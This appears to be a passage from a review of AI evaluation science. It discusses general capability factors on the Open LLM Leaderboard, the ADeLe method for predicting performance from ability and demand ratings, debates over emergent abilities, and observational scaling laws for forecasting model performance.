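Larger models did better on all six benchmarks mainly because they scored higher on the general factor. They had a further advantage on MMLU-Pro beyond what the general factor explains, which fits Li's evidence that storing more facts takes more parameters. Ilić and Gignac's results are consistent with this. Their smaller factor for reading and knowledge has a linear correlation of only 0.11 with parameter count but a rank correlation of 0.42, so the relationship is stronger than the linear correlation suggests.

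The tiny effects for GPQA and BIG-Bench Hard do not support Hardy and colleagues' inference that increasing size brings diminishing returns for complex reasoning, because the general factor already accounts for the improvement that these benchmarks share with the others. A larger model can be much better at reasoning while the factor specific to a reasoning benchmark stays the same. The effect for MuSR is close to zero, though Hardy and colleagues describe it as slightly negative and their table of estimates gives +0.04.

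Some differences between models had little to do with size. Models that used a chat template, a fixed format for conversations, scored 1.82 units higher on the IFEval factor and 1.03 units lower on the MuSR factor. The IFEval effect was very stable, but the MuSR effect varied a lot between analyses, with a reliability of 0.47. Training a model to follow instructions usually leaves its parameter count unchanged, so measures of size don't reflect this sort of improvement.

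### How reliable the effect of size is

In this study, reliability is the square of the average effect divided by the sum of that square and the variance of the effect. A value of 0.5 means the effect typically varies by as much as its average. For raw benchmark scores, the reliability of the effect of size was 0.53. If a tenfold increase in parameters added 10 points on average, increases of 1 point or 19 points would be ordinary. The general factor's reliability of 0.97 means a typical variation of only about 18% of the average effect.

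Hardy and colleagues warn in a footnote that the 0.97 for general capability and the 0.53 for scores are not directly exchangeable. The lower figure reflects variation between benchmarks, contributors, network designs and kinds of training. Differences between benchmarks alone make up 30% of it, and a single general factor cannot vary between benchmarks. The higher figure, as they calculate it, mainly reflects how much the estimate changes from one sample of questions to another. The general factor does rise steadily with size on this leaderboard, but how much more steadily than a raw score remains unclear.

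The effect of model size can also be reliable while leaving much of the variation in scores unexplained. Hardy and colleagues link about 40% of the variance in raw scores to size, but this includes effects that differ between benchmarks and between contributors. The average effect, which a forecaster could apply to any model, accounts for 13.5%. That share rises to 26% after excluding variance due to differences in benchmark difficulty, close to the 29% of variance in the general factor that parameter count explains in Ilić and Gignac's data.

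### Answers that depend on one another

Factor models assume that ability explains all the correlation between answers. A strict answer format can violate this assumption by creating local dependence, which is correlation that ability does not explain. Suppose every model in an equally able group has an independent 60% chance of knowing the answer to each of two questions. If one model in five never uses the required format and so fails both, scores on the two questions will correlate at 0.23, entirely because of the format.

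Hardy and colleagues found links of this kind under every structure they tested, including the bifactor model. To test how much the benchmark labels mattered, they shuffled the questions between benchmarks and refitted the models. The bifactor model's CFI dropped only from 0.84 to 0.80, both below the usual minimum of 0.90. A benchmark's label is therefore a poor guide to which questions go together. Questions about instructions and questions about soft reasoning had some of the strongest leftover relationships, perhaps because the same training affects both.

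These links make the general factor harder to interpret. In human data, bifactor models tend to exaggerate the general factor and absorb dependence between questions. Hardy and colleagues note that it is not known whether this also happens with language models. If larger models are also better at following an answer format, some of the relationship between size and the general factor could come from that ability rather than from problem-solving.

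Dependence between questions is one reason to doubt small differences on a leaderboard. When Hardy and colleagues ranked the models by their corrected general factor, the order stayed similar, with a rank correlation of 0.86. But only one of the roughly 43 models in the leaderboard's top 1% remained in the top 1%, while 64% of the models at the bottom stayed there.

The corrected ranking may still be wrong. Estimates of this kind combine a model's answers with the performance expected from its size and training, so they may lower the score of a small model that answers unusually well. The top scores are also close, so almost any change of method will reorder them. A buyer could use the leaderboard to tell strong models from weak ones, but not to pick the best model.

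### From open models to frontier systems

On the Open LLM Leaderboard, parameter count explains between a quarter and a half of the differences in general capability, depending on the method. It also explains some of the differences in knowledge. It does not explain why some models do better than others of the same size across many tasks at once. The quality and amount of training data are likely causes, but neither Kearns nor Hardy and colleagues had measurements of them. The account that submitted a model explained about 9% of the variance in raw scores, twice as much as the design of the network. This is consistent with developers' training methods affecting the scores.

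These percentages may not apply to the leading commercial systems. The leaderboard's models are all open, and Hardy and colleagues caution that they do not represent language models in general. The leaderboard also stopped taking submissions in March 2025, when its creators judged that its benchmarks did not assess the reasoning and agentic abilities of newer models.

The general factor itself does seem to carry over. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* found a single factor in data from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests both commercial and open models. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) found that a single factor explains almost 70% of the variance in another collection of answers, though up to three factors were stronger than chance would produce. Neither result shows how much of the general factor model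 size accounts for.

Size probably explains a smaller share of the variance in the general factor among frontier models, if they differ less in size than the models on the leaderboard, where the largest has more than 100 times as many parameters as the smallest. If the correlation between size and the general factor is 0.54 in a varied sample, the same relationship would produce a correlation of about 0.3 among models whose sizes are half as spread out on a logarithmic scale. Size would then account for 9% of the variance instead of 29%.

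Researchers cannot properly check whether the general factor is just model size when developers keep parameter counts secret. *The LALA Benchmark* (2026) tested 17 models on 236 questions on literary and linguistic analysis. Parameter count had a rank correlation of 0.68 with the average score, but this figure depended on estimated sizes for three proprietary models. Among the 14 models with published sizes, no association between size and the quality of answers was statistically significant. With so few models, a correlation has to exceed about 0.53 to be statistically significant at the usual threshold, so the study could easily have missed a moderate effect.

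## Predicting success on new tasks from an ability profile

Two models of the same size and general ability may still perform differently on a particular job, because one is better at reasoning and the other has more medical knowledge. A hospital that wants a model to draft discharge letters therefore needs to know which abilities the letters require, at what level, and whether the model has them. A parameter count or an overall score doesn't provide this information. An ability profile gives a system's estimated level on each of several abilities, which can be compared with the levels a task requires. If the comparison works, it could predict success on tasks the model has never tried.

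### From constructs to untested tasks

Wang and colleagues, whose paper also appeared in *Communications of the ACM* in 2026, make the general case for such predictions. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A fairly small number of constructs underlies a system's performance on many different tasks.
2. Testers can measure those constructs.
3. New tasks draw on the same constructs.
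4. Testers can therefore predict performance on tasks that nobody has tried.

Wang and colleagues suggest that the constructs for a general medical assistant might be communication, clinical reasoning and problem solving. They believe that if a system excels at all three, testers could "confidently predict its performance as a general medical assistant" without trying it on particular medical tasks.

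The factor studies give some support to the idea that a few constructs are enough, at least for summarising scores on existing tests. The premise that new tasks draw on the same constructs is harder to defend, because nobody can check it before seeing the task. An assistant that excels at communication, clinical reasoning and problem solving could still fail to find one old allergy in 300 pages of hospital records. The experts could then add attention to their list, but only after seeing the task.

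The argument also leaves out how much of each construct the new task requires and whether strength in one construct can make up for weakness in another. A forecaster needs to know both. The required level matters because mediocre clinical reasoning may be good enough for appointment reminders but dangerous for diagnosis.

Most of the evidence Wang and colleagues give for prediction comes from studies of people. Researchers have predicted students' grades from their cognitive ability, self-esteem and hope. Personality measures also predict health and job satisfaction. But Wang and colleagues warn that human tests may not work on AI systems, and that warning applies to this evidence too. Any confidence in predictions about AI systems therefore has to come from a record of successful predictions about them.

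### Rating what a task demands

Zhou and colleagues, three of whom also worked on the earlier paper, turned this approach into a working method and tested its predictions. Their method, ADeLe, places the demands of a task and the abilities of a model on the same scales. Microsoft's *ADeLe* gives the full name as "AI Evaluation with Demand Levels".

There are 18 scales, each with a written rubric:

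| Group | Scales |
|---|---|
| Cognitive abilities (11) | Attention; verbal comprehension; verbal expression; learning and abstraction; identifying relevant information; critical thinking; knowing what one knows; modelling other minds; logical reasoning; quantitative reasoning; spatial reasoning |
| Knowledge (5) | Everyday life; applied sciences; formal sciences; natural sciences; social sciences and humanities |
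| Other sources of difficulty (2) | Atypicality (how unlikely the item is to have appeared before); volume (how long it takes a competent person) |

Each rubric describes levels from 0, for no demand, to 5+, and gives three examples of each level. On the attention scale, "Is Madrid the capital of Spain?" is at level 0, and finding the only blue car in a car park full of red ones is at level 1. An item can have a high level on one scale and zero on another. For example, a false-belief passage like those Trott and colleagues used may be at level 4 for modelling other minds and at 0 for quantitative reasoning.

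To make the scales comparable, Zhou and colleagues used a rule of thumb that about a tenth as many people can solve an item at each level as at the level below. Under this rule, roughly one person in 100 could solve an item at level 3, and one in 10,000 an item at level 5. They based the rule on education statistics for the knowledge scales and extended it to the other scales, without testing the items on large samples of people.

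The levels are also meant to have meaningful ratios, so that level 6 is twice as demanding as level 3. But under the rule for assigning levels, a thousand times fewer people could solve a level 6 item than a level 3 item. Level 6 is twice as demanding only on a logarithmic scale, which is a choice of formula, as it is for the Epoch Capabilities Index.

OpenAI's GPT-4o rated each item on each scale. It received the scale's rubric and the item, reasoned step by step and gave a level. It gave one medical question a 5 for applied sciences, 4 for natural sciences, 3 for logical reasoning, 2 for quantitative reasoning and 0 for modelling other minds. A nineteenth rating, unguessability, is the percentage chance that a guess would be wrong, so a question with four answer options gets 75.

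The test battery has 16,108 items from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks. Each item was rated on the 18 scales, for a total of 289,944 ratings. Zhou and colleagues first left out tasks that needed long passages or had several valid answers. From the remaining 21,996 items, they removed those that GPT-4o labelled as ambiguous, subjective or wrongly answered in the key, and those on which two language models gave different verdicts on whether GPT-4o's answer was right. These exclusions make the results less noisy, but they also leave the battery without items that closely resemble a discharge letter.

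### From answers to an ability profile

Zhou and colleagues tested 15 models on the battery: six from OpenAI, five LLaMA models from Meta and four small DeepSeek models distilled from a larger one. To estimate a model's ability on a scale, they calculated how often it succeeded at each level. But an item that needs little logic may be hard for another reason, so at each level they kept only items with no higher demand on any other scale. The medical question counts at level 5 for applied sciences but not at level 3 for logical reasoning, because a model that failed it might have lacked the medical knowledge.

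They then fitted an S-shaped curve, which they call a characteristic curve, to show how the model's chance of success falls as the demand level rises. The model's ability is the level at which that chance is 50%. For knowledge of natural sciences, 3,785 items remained. LLaMA-3.1-405B answered 62% of them correctly and had an ability of 4.3. Adding hundreds of copies of the level 5 items would lower its average score to below 40%, but would not change its success rate at each level or its ability.

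This ability also doesn't depend on which other models took the test, whereas factor scores and the abilities in item response theory usually do. It still depends on the battery. If the natural science items at level 4 also required level 4 reasoning, a model that knows a lot but reasons poorly would get a lower estimate for knowledge. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that correlations between demands can affect the curves in this way.

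Repeating the process for all 18 scales gives the ability profile. A shorter battery of 6,179 items, without most of the near-duplicates, produced almost the same profiles.

### Matching abilities with demands

Zhou and colleagues illustrate prediction with an example that uses four abilities. A model has ability levels of 1, 2, 4 and 2, and a task demands levels of 0, 4, 1 and 0. A standard S-curve with a slope of 1 converts the difference between the model's level and the task's demand on each ability into a chance of success.

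| | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's ability | 1 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Task's demand | 0 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Difference | +1 | −2 | +3 | +2 |
| Chance of success | 73% | 12% | 95% | 88% |

The model is predicted to fail because its second ability is two levels below what the task demands, although it exceeds the demands on three others. Raising the second ability from 2 to 5, or lowering the task's demand for it from 4 to 1, would increase the predicted chance of success from 12% to 73%.

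An overall prediction requires a rule for combining the four chances. If the task needs all four abilities and the chances are independent, multiplying them gives 7%. A plain average gives 67%, because the strong abilities make up for the weak one. Zhou and colleagues tried three kinds of average, and the one that ranked items best falls between the plain average and the geometric mean. For these four chances it gives 57%, so it would not predict failure on this item, even though the item illustrates a clear failure.

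The problem gets worse as the number of scales grows. Suppose a model is three levels above the demand on 17 scales and two levels below it on the 18th. The geometric mean, which penalises weaknesses more than the best formula does, still gives an 85% chance of success.

The best formula still ranked items fairly well. Its AUROC, the chance that it ranks an item the model solved above one the model failed, averaged 0.757. This is the most direct test of whether a profile predicts performance, because the formula uses only the abilities, the demands and the chance of guessing. But the abilities came from the same battery as the items, and Zhou and colleagues give no separate results for withheld tasks or benchmarks.

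### Results on withheld tasks and benchmarks

For their main results, Zhou and colleagues used a random forest, a program that builds many decision trees and averages their predictions. It does not use the ability profile. A tree might split items by whether they need logical reasoning above level 3, then by whether they need much knowledge of medicine. For each of the 15 models, the program was trained on the 19 ratings of every training item and whether the model had solved it, and learned from these which demands the model could not meet. Training took about 4 seconds per model.

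The predictor based on ability profiles was compared with a random forest that used a numerical summary of the words in each question, and with a small LLaMA model fine-tuned on the questions. The fine-tuning took 300 hours on a graphics chip. Besides AUROC, the comparison covered calibration, which is how closely the predicted chances match actual success rates. If a predictor gives 100 items an 80% chance each and the model solves 70, the gap is 0.10. The calibration error averages such gaps over ten bands of predicted chance, with more weight on bands that contain more items.

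| | Demand levels | Word summary | Fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC, new items | 0.839 | 0.805 | 0.840 |
| AUROC, new tasks | 0.810 | 0.740 | 0.788 |
| AUROC, new benchmarks | 0.747 | 0.480 | 0.692 |
| Calibration error, new items | 0.011 | 0.032 | 0.043 |
| Calibration error, new tasks | 0.022 | 0.047 | 0.075 |
| Calibration error, new benchmarks | 0.037 | 0.114 | 0.121 |

On new tasks, predictions from the demand levels separated successes from failures only slightly better than the fine-tuned model's did, but their calibration error was less than a third as large. Both advantages were larger in absolute terms on new benchmarks. Good calibration helps a buyer estimate how many of 1,000 items a model will solve, but is little help in identifying which ones. On familiar benchmarks, predicting a model's average score for every item is also well calibrated, even though it gives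 every item the same chance of success.

The results behind these averages differ widely between kinds of model. Between new items and new benchmarks, the AUROC fell from 0.88 to 0.83 for GPT-4o, but from 0.85 to 0.71 for o1, OpenAI's first full reasoning model and the strongest of the 15. The other reasoning models had AUROCs between 0.68 and 0.73 on new benchmarks. The fine-tuned model's AUROC for o1 on new benchmarks was 0.704, so the demand levels had almost no advantage in discrimination, though their calibration error was far lower (0.015 against 0.095). Today's leading models also reason at length, so about 0.7 is probably a better guide than 0.75 to how well the method would work for them.

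Zhou and colleagues attribute the decline to gaps in the battery, which has few very hard items and many benchmarks whose demands hardly overlap. They expect that better coverage would make predictions for new benchmarks as good as those for new items, but they have not tested this.

The 2025 preprint tests how many ratings the predictor needs. With six of the 19 ratings, its AUROC on new benchmarks was 0.742, barely below its score with all 19. This fits the premise that a few constructs are enough, but it also makes successful prediction weak evidence for 18 separate abilities. The preprint does not compare the predictor with one that uses a single overall difficulty rating, a test that would show how much the separate scales add.

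Another test predicted success using only atypicality, volume and unguessability, none of which is a cognitive ability. These three ratings gave an AUROC of 0.742 on new items from familiar benchmarks and 0.644 on new benchmarks. Much of the predictability of familiar benchmarks therefore comes from how unusual, long and guessable the items are. The remaining ratings alone reached 0.731 on new benchmarks, so predictions there depend mostly on the ability and knowledge scales.

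Zhou and colleagues claim in the abstract of the 2026 *Nature* version that the scales "robustly predict AI performance for new task instances". The results support this best for text questions with answers that a program can check, because all 20 benchmarks consist of such questions. For these, a forecaster can use ADeLe to predict performance on a new kind of task before any model has tried it, by writing sample items and having GPT-4o rate them. The forecaster has to know the task well enough to write the samples. The Epoch Capabilities Index, by contrast, needs some models' scores on a benchmark before it can predict other models' scores.

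### What the ratings show about benchmarks and models

The ratings can also show whether a benchmark measures what its makers claim. Zhou and colleagues look for sensitivity, meaning that the items cover a range of levels on the intended ability, and specificity, meaning that they require little else. Many of the 20 benchmarks lack one or the other. The makers of one, a civil service examination, describe it as a test of logical reasoning, but its items also require considerable ability on nearly every other scale, so a low score could reflect poor comprehension or missing knowledge.

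Zhou and colleagues also criticise three benchmarks of reasoning about time, including TimeQA, for covering too narrow a range of demands. This criticism is less well supported, because none of the 18 scales measures reasoning about time. Most benchmarks in the battery place no demand on spatial reasoning or on modelling other minds, so a high average score across the battery is weak evidence of either ability.

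Knowledge mostly increased with model size. It was high in very large models and lower in small and distilled ones, which agrees with Li's evidence that a model needs more parameters to store more facts. Reasoning models were clearly better at logical and quantitative reasoning, identifying relevant information and modelling other minds. Even a distilled model with 7 billion parameters showed these advantages, although only about 300 items tested the modelling of other minds.

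Zhou and colleagues attribute the gains to chain of thought, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. But they also asked the other models to reason step by step, and allowed them only 2,000 tokens per answer, compared with 16,384 for the reasoning models. The gains may come from training models to reason at length, the higher token limit, or both. The study also did not test ordinary versions of the Qwen models on which the DeepSeek models are based, which would have separated the effect of reasoning training from other differences between the model families.

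Within the LLaMA and DeepSeek families, abilities rose with size but improved little between the second-largest model and the largest. Average scores can level off because they approach 100%, but that cannot explain this result, since the ability scale has no upper limit. The evidence is thin because each family provides only one such comparison, and the two largest LLaMA models belong to different releases.

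### How far to trust the ratings

To check GPT-4o's ratings, Zhou and colleagues had five people rate 900 items, three to an item. The raters then discussed large disagreements and agreed on a level. The index of agreement is 1 when ratings are identical and 0 when they vary as much as random ones, and researchers usually accept 0.7 or higher. It averaged 0.83 among the raters before discussion and 0.86 between their final ratings and GPT-4o's.

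Those figures allow for frequent small disagreements. Two raters who always differed by one level on this six-level scale would still score about 0.83. By the rule of thumb, one level is a tenfold difference in how many people can solve the item. All five raters were co-authors of the paper, so outside raters might agree less.

A consistent bias in GPT-4o's ratings would do little harm to the random forest's predictions, because the forest is trained on ratings with the same bias. The bias would matter more for the ability profiles. A stricter language model could rate every item a level higher, and the same AI system would then appear more able. The scales are absolute only as long as the rater applies them in the same way.

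GPT-4o was also one of the 15 models tested, and its results on new items were the easiest to predict. Its role as rater probably doesn't explain this, because the two methods that did not use its ratings also predicted GPT-4o best. Removing items on which graders disagreed about GPT-4o's answers could have helped all three methods.

Zhou and colleagues describe their explanations of success and failure as causal, which goes beyond their evidence. A model may fail items that demand a lot of logic because of something else those items have in common. A better test would be to rewrite an item so that it needs less logic but is otherwise the same, and see whether the model then solves it. The study did not do this.

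Bean, Seedat and colleagues (2025), a separate team, provide some evidence that the ratings are useful. In *Scales++*, they used the ratings for a different purpose, to estimate a model's score on a whole benchmark from a small part of it. They had GPT-4o rate every item on 16 of the scales, grouped items with similar demands, and ran the model on one item from each group. They then combined a weighted average of these results with predictions for the remaining items based on their demand levels.

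They tested the method on an earlier version of the Open LLM Leaderboard, with 28,659 items. With 0.25% of the items, or about 70, its estimates were off by 3.2 percentage points on average, compared with 4.2 for random selection and 3.5 for a method based on item response theory. With 2% of the items, the method and random selection were both off by 1.4 points. The ratings therefore help mainly when testers can use very few items.

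Bean and colleagues also applied the ratings to newer models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions. With 1% of the items, the average error was 3.5 points, compared with 5.3 for random selection. With 2%, it was 2.9, compared with 3.2. GPT-4o's ratings were therefore informative even for questions it could not answer itself. However, the test involved only six models, and it does not replicate the predictions for unfamiliar benchmarks because the method first runs each model on part of the benchmark.

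### Very hard and very long tasks

The scales have no upper limit, but the battery has few good items at level 5 or above. The best models still solve many of these, so their success rates don't fall to 50% within the range of the data. Zhou and colleagues complete the curves by assuming that success drops to zero by level 20. A strong model's exact ability estimate therefore depends heavily on the shape of the curve.

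Suppose a model solves 90% of level 5 items. Its success rate falls to 50% at level 7.2 if its curve has a slope of 1, and at level 9.4 if the slope is 0.5. Both curves are close to zero by level 20. At level 3, where there are data to check them, they predict success rates of 98.5% and 96%. A few wrong answer keys could hide that difference, so the test can't show whether the model's ability is 7 or 9. Models released since the study are stronger than o1, which already solved 84% of the battery, and are likely to have this problem on more scales. Zhou and colleagues propose adding harder items and a second set of rubrics to divide the items now at 5+ into levels from 5 to 10+.

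Success on long tasks is also hard to predict because the chance of an error grows with the number of steps. If a model gets each of ten additions right 95% of the time, it gets all ten right only about 60% of the time, even though no single addition is harder. The volume scale, which rises with the logarithm of the time a person needs, partly accounts for this. But the battery consists of questions that a model answers in one go, whereas an agentic task might involve 100 actions, each depending on the results of earlier ones.

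In a long task, noticing and repairing mistakes can matter more than avoiding them. A model with a 1% chance of error at each of 100 steps finishes without an error 37% of the time. If it also catches and repairs nine errors out of ten, it succeeds about 90% of the time. Two models with similar profiles on single questions could differ this much on a long task, and the harness that stores their notes and runs their tools could add to the difference. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the battery has few items that test how models act and adapt over time, and that the rubrics don't cover images or robotics.

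A profile of abilities also leaves out propensities, or how a system tends to behave. The model drafting discharge letters may be able to check every dose against the patient's record but not do so unless someone asks. *Recent progress on the science of evaluations* describes an extension to propensities as a future step. Its author, a secondary author of the ADeLe paper, warns of a likely bias in that paper's favour. Propensities would need a different kind of scale, because more of a propensity is not always better. For example, a good assistant questions some of its instructions but not all of them.

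## Predicting abilities that no existing model has shown

In 2022, the largest language models did no better than guessing on dozens of BIG-Bench tasks. A forecaster could have asked when a future model would succeed at those tasks, and the tests for checking the answer already existed. A forecaster could also have asked whether that model would do something nobody had thought to test. Most research concerns the first question, and its methods help much less with the second.

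### Abilities that appear suddenly

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay et al., 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, and lists dozens of examples. On a set of arithmetic problems with two- and three-digit numbers, the scores of GPT-3 models stayed close to zero across several orders of magnitude of training compute, then rose sharply at about 2 × 10²² FLOP. The scores of Google's LaMDA models made the same jump at about 10²³ FLOP. Someone extending the flat part of such a curve would have predicted that the next model would fail too, so the paper concludes that extrapolating from small models cannot predict these abilities.

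A forecast based on an existing model's failures could be badly wrong. GPT-3 did no better than chance on Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Its developers suggested that the network's design or training objective might be the cause. Google later trained PaLM, a model of the same general design, with about eight times as much compute, and it scored above chance.

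The amount of compute at which an ability appears can vary between models. A 62-billion-parameter version of PaLM scored above chance on 14 BIG-Bench tasks on which larger LaMDA and GPT-3 models had not, even though it was trained with less compute than either. Wei and colleagues suggest that better training data may be one reason.

### The scoring objection

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the scoring rule creates many of the sudden jumps in ability seen as models grow. Suppose a task has ten steps, and a model earns a point only if it gets all ten right. If the steps are independent and the model is equally likely to succeed at each, raising its success rate per step from 80% to 95% raises its chance of earning the point from about 11% to about 60%.

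| Chance of getting each step right | Average number of steps right | Chance of getting all ten right |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 0.1% |
| 80% | 8 | 11% |
| 90% | 9 | 35% |
| 99% | 9.9 | 90% |

If a task has ten steps and a model earns a point only by getting them all right, then as the model improves at each step, the average number of correct steps rises steadily, while the chance of earning a point stays near zero for a long time and then climbs. A small test makes the climb look even more abrupt. A model with a 50% chance of getting each step right has a 91% chance of scoring zero on a test of 100 such tasks, so it would appear to lack the ability completely.

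More than 92% of the emergent abilities identified in BIG-Bench appeared under one of two scoring rules. The first gives a point only for an exact match with the correct answer. The second gives a point if the model assigns its highest probability to the correct option. On a two-option question, a model that raises the probability of the correct option from 10% to 45% gains nothing under the second rule, but a further rise to 55% earns the whole point.

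Schaeffer and colleagues tested their explanation by having four models from the GPT-3 family, with 350 million to 175 billion parameters, multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers. With exact-match scoring, the ability to produce longer answers seemed to appear suddenly. When the researchers rescored the same answers by the number of token changes needed to correct them, performance improved smoothly with size. When they used more test problems, even the smallest model beat chance under exact-match scoring.

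They also created a jump in measured ability on purpose by changing the scoring. Image-recognition networks that improved gradually at identifying handwritten characters seemed to acquire the skill suddenly when they had to identify several in a row to earn a point.

Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that loss on the correct answers fell as models grew, even among small models whose scores were still at chance. But they considered the scoring rule at best a partial explanation, because it does not explain why the individual steps improve.

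All-or-nothing scoring hides the start of an improvement in arithmetic but does not explain its speed. If every token in an answer has the same loss, the chance of getting all L tokens right is exp(−L × loss). Raising that chance from 10% to 90% requires the loss to fall about 22-fold, however long the answer is. By Kaplan and colleagues' formula, ten times as many parameters reduce the loss on ordinary text by only 16%. At that rate, the rise would take more than 17 tenfold increases in size. If accuracy in arithmetic rises from 10% to 90% over one or two tenfold increases, the loss on arithmetic must be falling much faster than the loss on text in general.

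### What remains of the jumps

Users often need the whole answer to be right. If a model copies a ten-digit account number and gets nine digits right, the payment still fails. The difference between 11% and 90% in the table matters to the person making the payment, whatever happens at each step. Schaeffer and colleagues accept that the best scoring rule may depend on what people want. They claim only that some reported emergent abilities are products of the analysis, not that language models cannot have such abilities.

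A smooth measure is still useful to a forecaster, who can predict success at each step and then calculate success on the whole task. But small errors grow in this calculation. On a ten-step task, a forecast of 99% success at each step implies that the model will complete the task 90% of the time. If the true figure for each step is 97%, the model will complete it 74% of the time.

Some jumps also remain when the scoring rule changes. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tests partly trained models on MMLU and C-Eval, a similar benchmark in Chinese, using two continuous measures: the probability that a model gives to the correct option, and the Brier score, which is based on the squared errors of the model's probabilities. Both began to improve markedly only when pre-training loss fell below a certain value. Schaeffer and colleagues had found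 that the LaMDA models' jumps disappeared under the Brier score, but they used different tasks, so both results may be right.

*Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) explains that this finding led to a new definition, in which an ability is emergent if models with higher pre-training loss lack it and models with lower loss have it. This definition improves on one based on size, because a small model can reach a low loss by training on more text. It does not solve the forecasting problem, because researchers can find the loss threshold only after some model has crossed it.

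Chance can also produce a jump. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) describes training runs that differ only in their random starting point. Their results fall into two separate groups, even though the average over many runs rises gradually. Suppose runs that acquire a skill score 90% and the rest score 10%. If 20% of runs acquire it at one size and 60% at a larger size, the average rises from 26% to 58%, but no run scores near either average. A developer who can afford only one large run might know the odds exactly and still fail to predict whether that run will acquire the skill.

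Researchers still disagree about whether abilities emerge suddenly. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) accepts the criticism of scoring rules but still reports discontinuous changes in small models. In October 2026, *Agentic Large Language Models* described the suddenness of emergent abilities as contested. For forecasters, though, predictable timing matters more than whether the rise is sudden, because they can anticipate even a steep rise if weaker models show where it begins.

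### Observational scaling laws

Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, combined the psychometric approach with measures of scale. They collected the scores of 77 base models from 21 families on eight benchmarks of knowledge, common sense, mathematics, programming, truthfulness and language understanding. Their method has three steps:

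1. Principal component analysis reduces each model's benchmark scores to three numbers. The first component, a weighted average of all the benchmarks, accounted for nearly 80% of the variance. The second gave more weight to mathematics and code, and the third mainly to programming. Together they accounted for about 97%.
2. Within each family, a straight line relates a component to the logarithm of training compute. For the first component, the R² was above 0.9. Each family has its own line, because some developers get more capability from the same compute.
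3. A logistic curve, the S-curve of item response theory, relates the components to accuracy on the target task. All the families share this curve.

In symbols, with S for the components and C for training compute, the last two steps are

S = θ log C + ν

accuracy = 1 / (1 + exp(−(βS + α)))

where θ and ν belong to the family and β and α belong to the task.

In an invented example with one component, one family follows S = log₁₀ C − 22, and the target task has β = 2 and α = −3. Models trained with 10²², 10²³ and 10²⁴ FLOP then have capabilities of 0, 1 and 2, and should score 5%, 27% and 73%. A second developer with better data follows S = log₁₀ C − 21.5. Its model trained with 10²³ FLOP has a capability of 1.5 and should score 50%. A forecast from compute alone would give the two models trained with 10²³ FLOP the same score.

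Such differences occur in the real data. Falcon-180B took 4.5 times as much compute to train as Llama-2-70B, yet both scored about 70% on MMLU.

To test the method, Ruan and colleagues fitted it to the 47 models trained with no more compute than Llama-2-7B (8.4 × 10²² FLOP), then predicted the scores of the 30 stronger ones. The targets were four tasks from Wei and colleagues' list of emergent abilities, two in arithmetic and two in language. Many of the weaker models already had nearly perfect scores on the arithmetic tasks, so the researchers cut the compute limit for those tasks to a quarter. They also removed the mathematics benchmark GSM8K from the predictors, since it might already measure the skills being predicted.

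The predictions were accurate on all four tasks, while forecasts from training compute had much larger errors. The apparent jumps were steep but smooth curves. They had looked like jumps because earlier studies often plotted only about five models across a huge range of sizes.

Ruan and colleagues also published their fitted formulas in May 2024, before some of the models used to test them had been released. Four months later, they checked the formulas against 20 newer models, including Llama-3.1-405B, and the predictions for the four tasks held up. This is better evidence than the first test because nobody could have adjusted the formulas to fit models that did not yet exist.

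However, the comparison with compute is not quite even, because Ruan and colleagues predicted a new model's performance on the target task from its own scores on the other benchmarks, which exist only after someone has built and tested the model. The published tests therefore show that the method can predict a strong model's results on one more task once the model has taken other tests. Forecasting a model that nobody has built also requires predicting its components from its family's line. This adds error, and a new family has no line yet.

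Ruan and colleagues also predicted agentic performance from scores on ordinary benchmarks, including HumanEval, which had a large weight. The predictions for GPT-4 and Claude 2 were accurate even though the models used for fitting had all scored much lower. But the researchers withheld only the top 10% of models, which left very few for testing the forecasts. They could not compare these forecasts with ones based on compute, because the developers had not disclosed how much compute their models used.

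Fitting the curve also requires some existing models to score above chance. In several cases, the models used for fitting scored only slightly above it, which was enough to locate the rise. Scores of 1%, 2% and 4%, for example, show a slope that a forecaster can extend. If every existing model is exactly at chance, a forecaster can't tell from their scores whether the next model will solve the task or no model will for a decade.

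### Forecasts of later models

Later results are mixed. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) compared six forecasting methods on 38 models. They then used one that predicts a model's Elo rating from its release date and its benchmark score from that rating, which is based on users' votes between pairs of answers. They forecast that the best agents would reach 87% on SWE-bench Verified by the beginning of 2026. OpenAI put the best score at 80.9% in February 2026.

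The forecast was six points too high, a small error for a prediction made about a year ahead. Pimpale and colleagues had thought it more likely to be too low, because it ignored recent gains from extra reasoning. The benchmark's faulty problems may be part of the explanation, because they limit how high a model can score, and a curve fitted to earlier, lower scores does not reflect that limit.

*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) reports more serious failures. It re-examines data from two earlier projects and finds that performance on a task usually followed no predictable scaling law. Some scores fell as models grew, some showed no trend and others jumped. Changing the training text or the text used to measure loss could change the pattern, so a law that held in one laboratory's set-up might not hold in another's. The paper attributes these failures to current practice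 and adds that better methods might overcome them.

Ruan and colleagues predicted from other test scores rather than from loss, so these failures do not directly contradict their results. Prediction from compute can be reliable too. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* cites evidence that accuracy often follows a simple law in controlled conditions. It also warns that developers can make performance look more predictable by training their models on the test tasks. A forecast may then succeed because developers prepared for a known benchmark, and that success is little evidence about tasks they did not prepare for.

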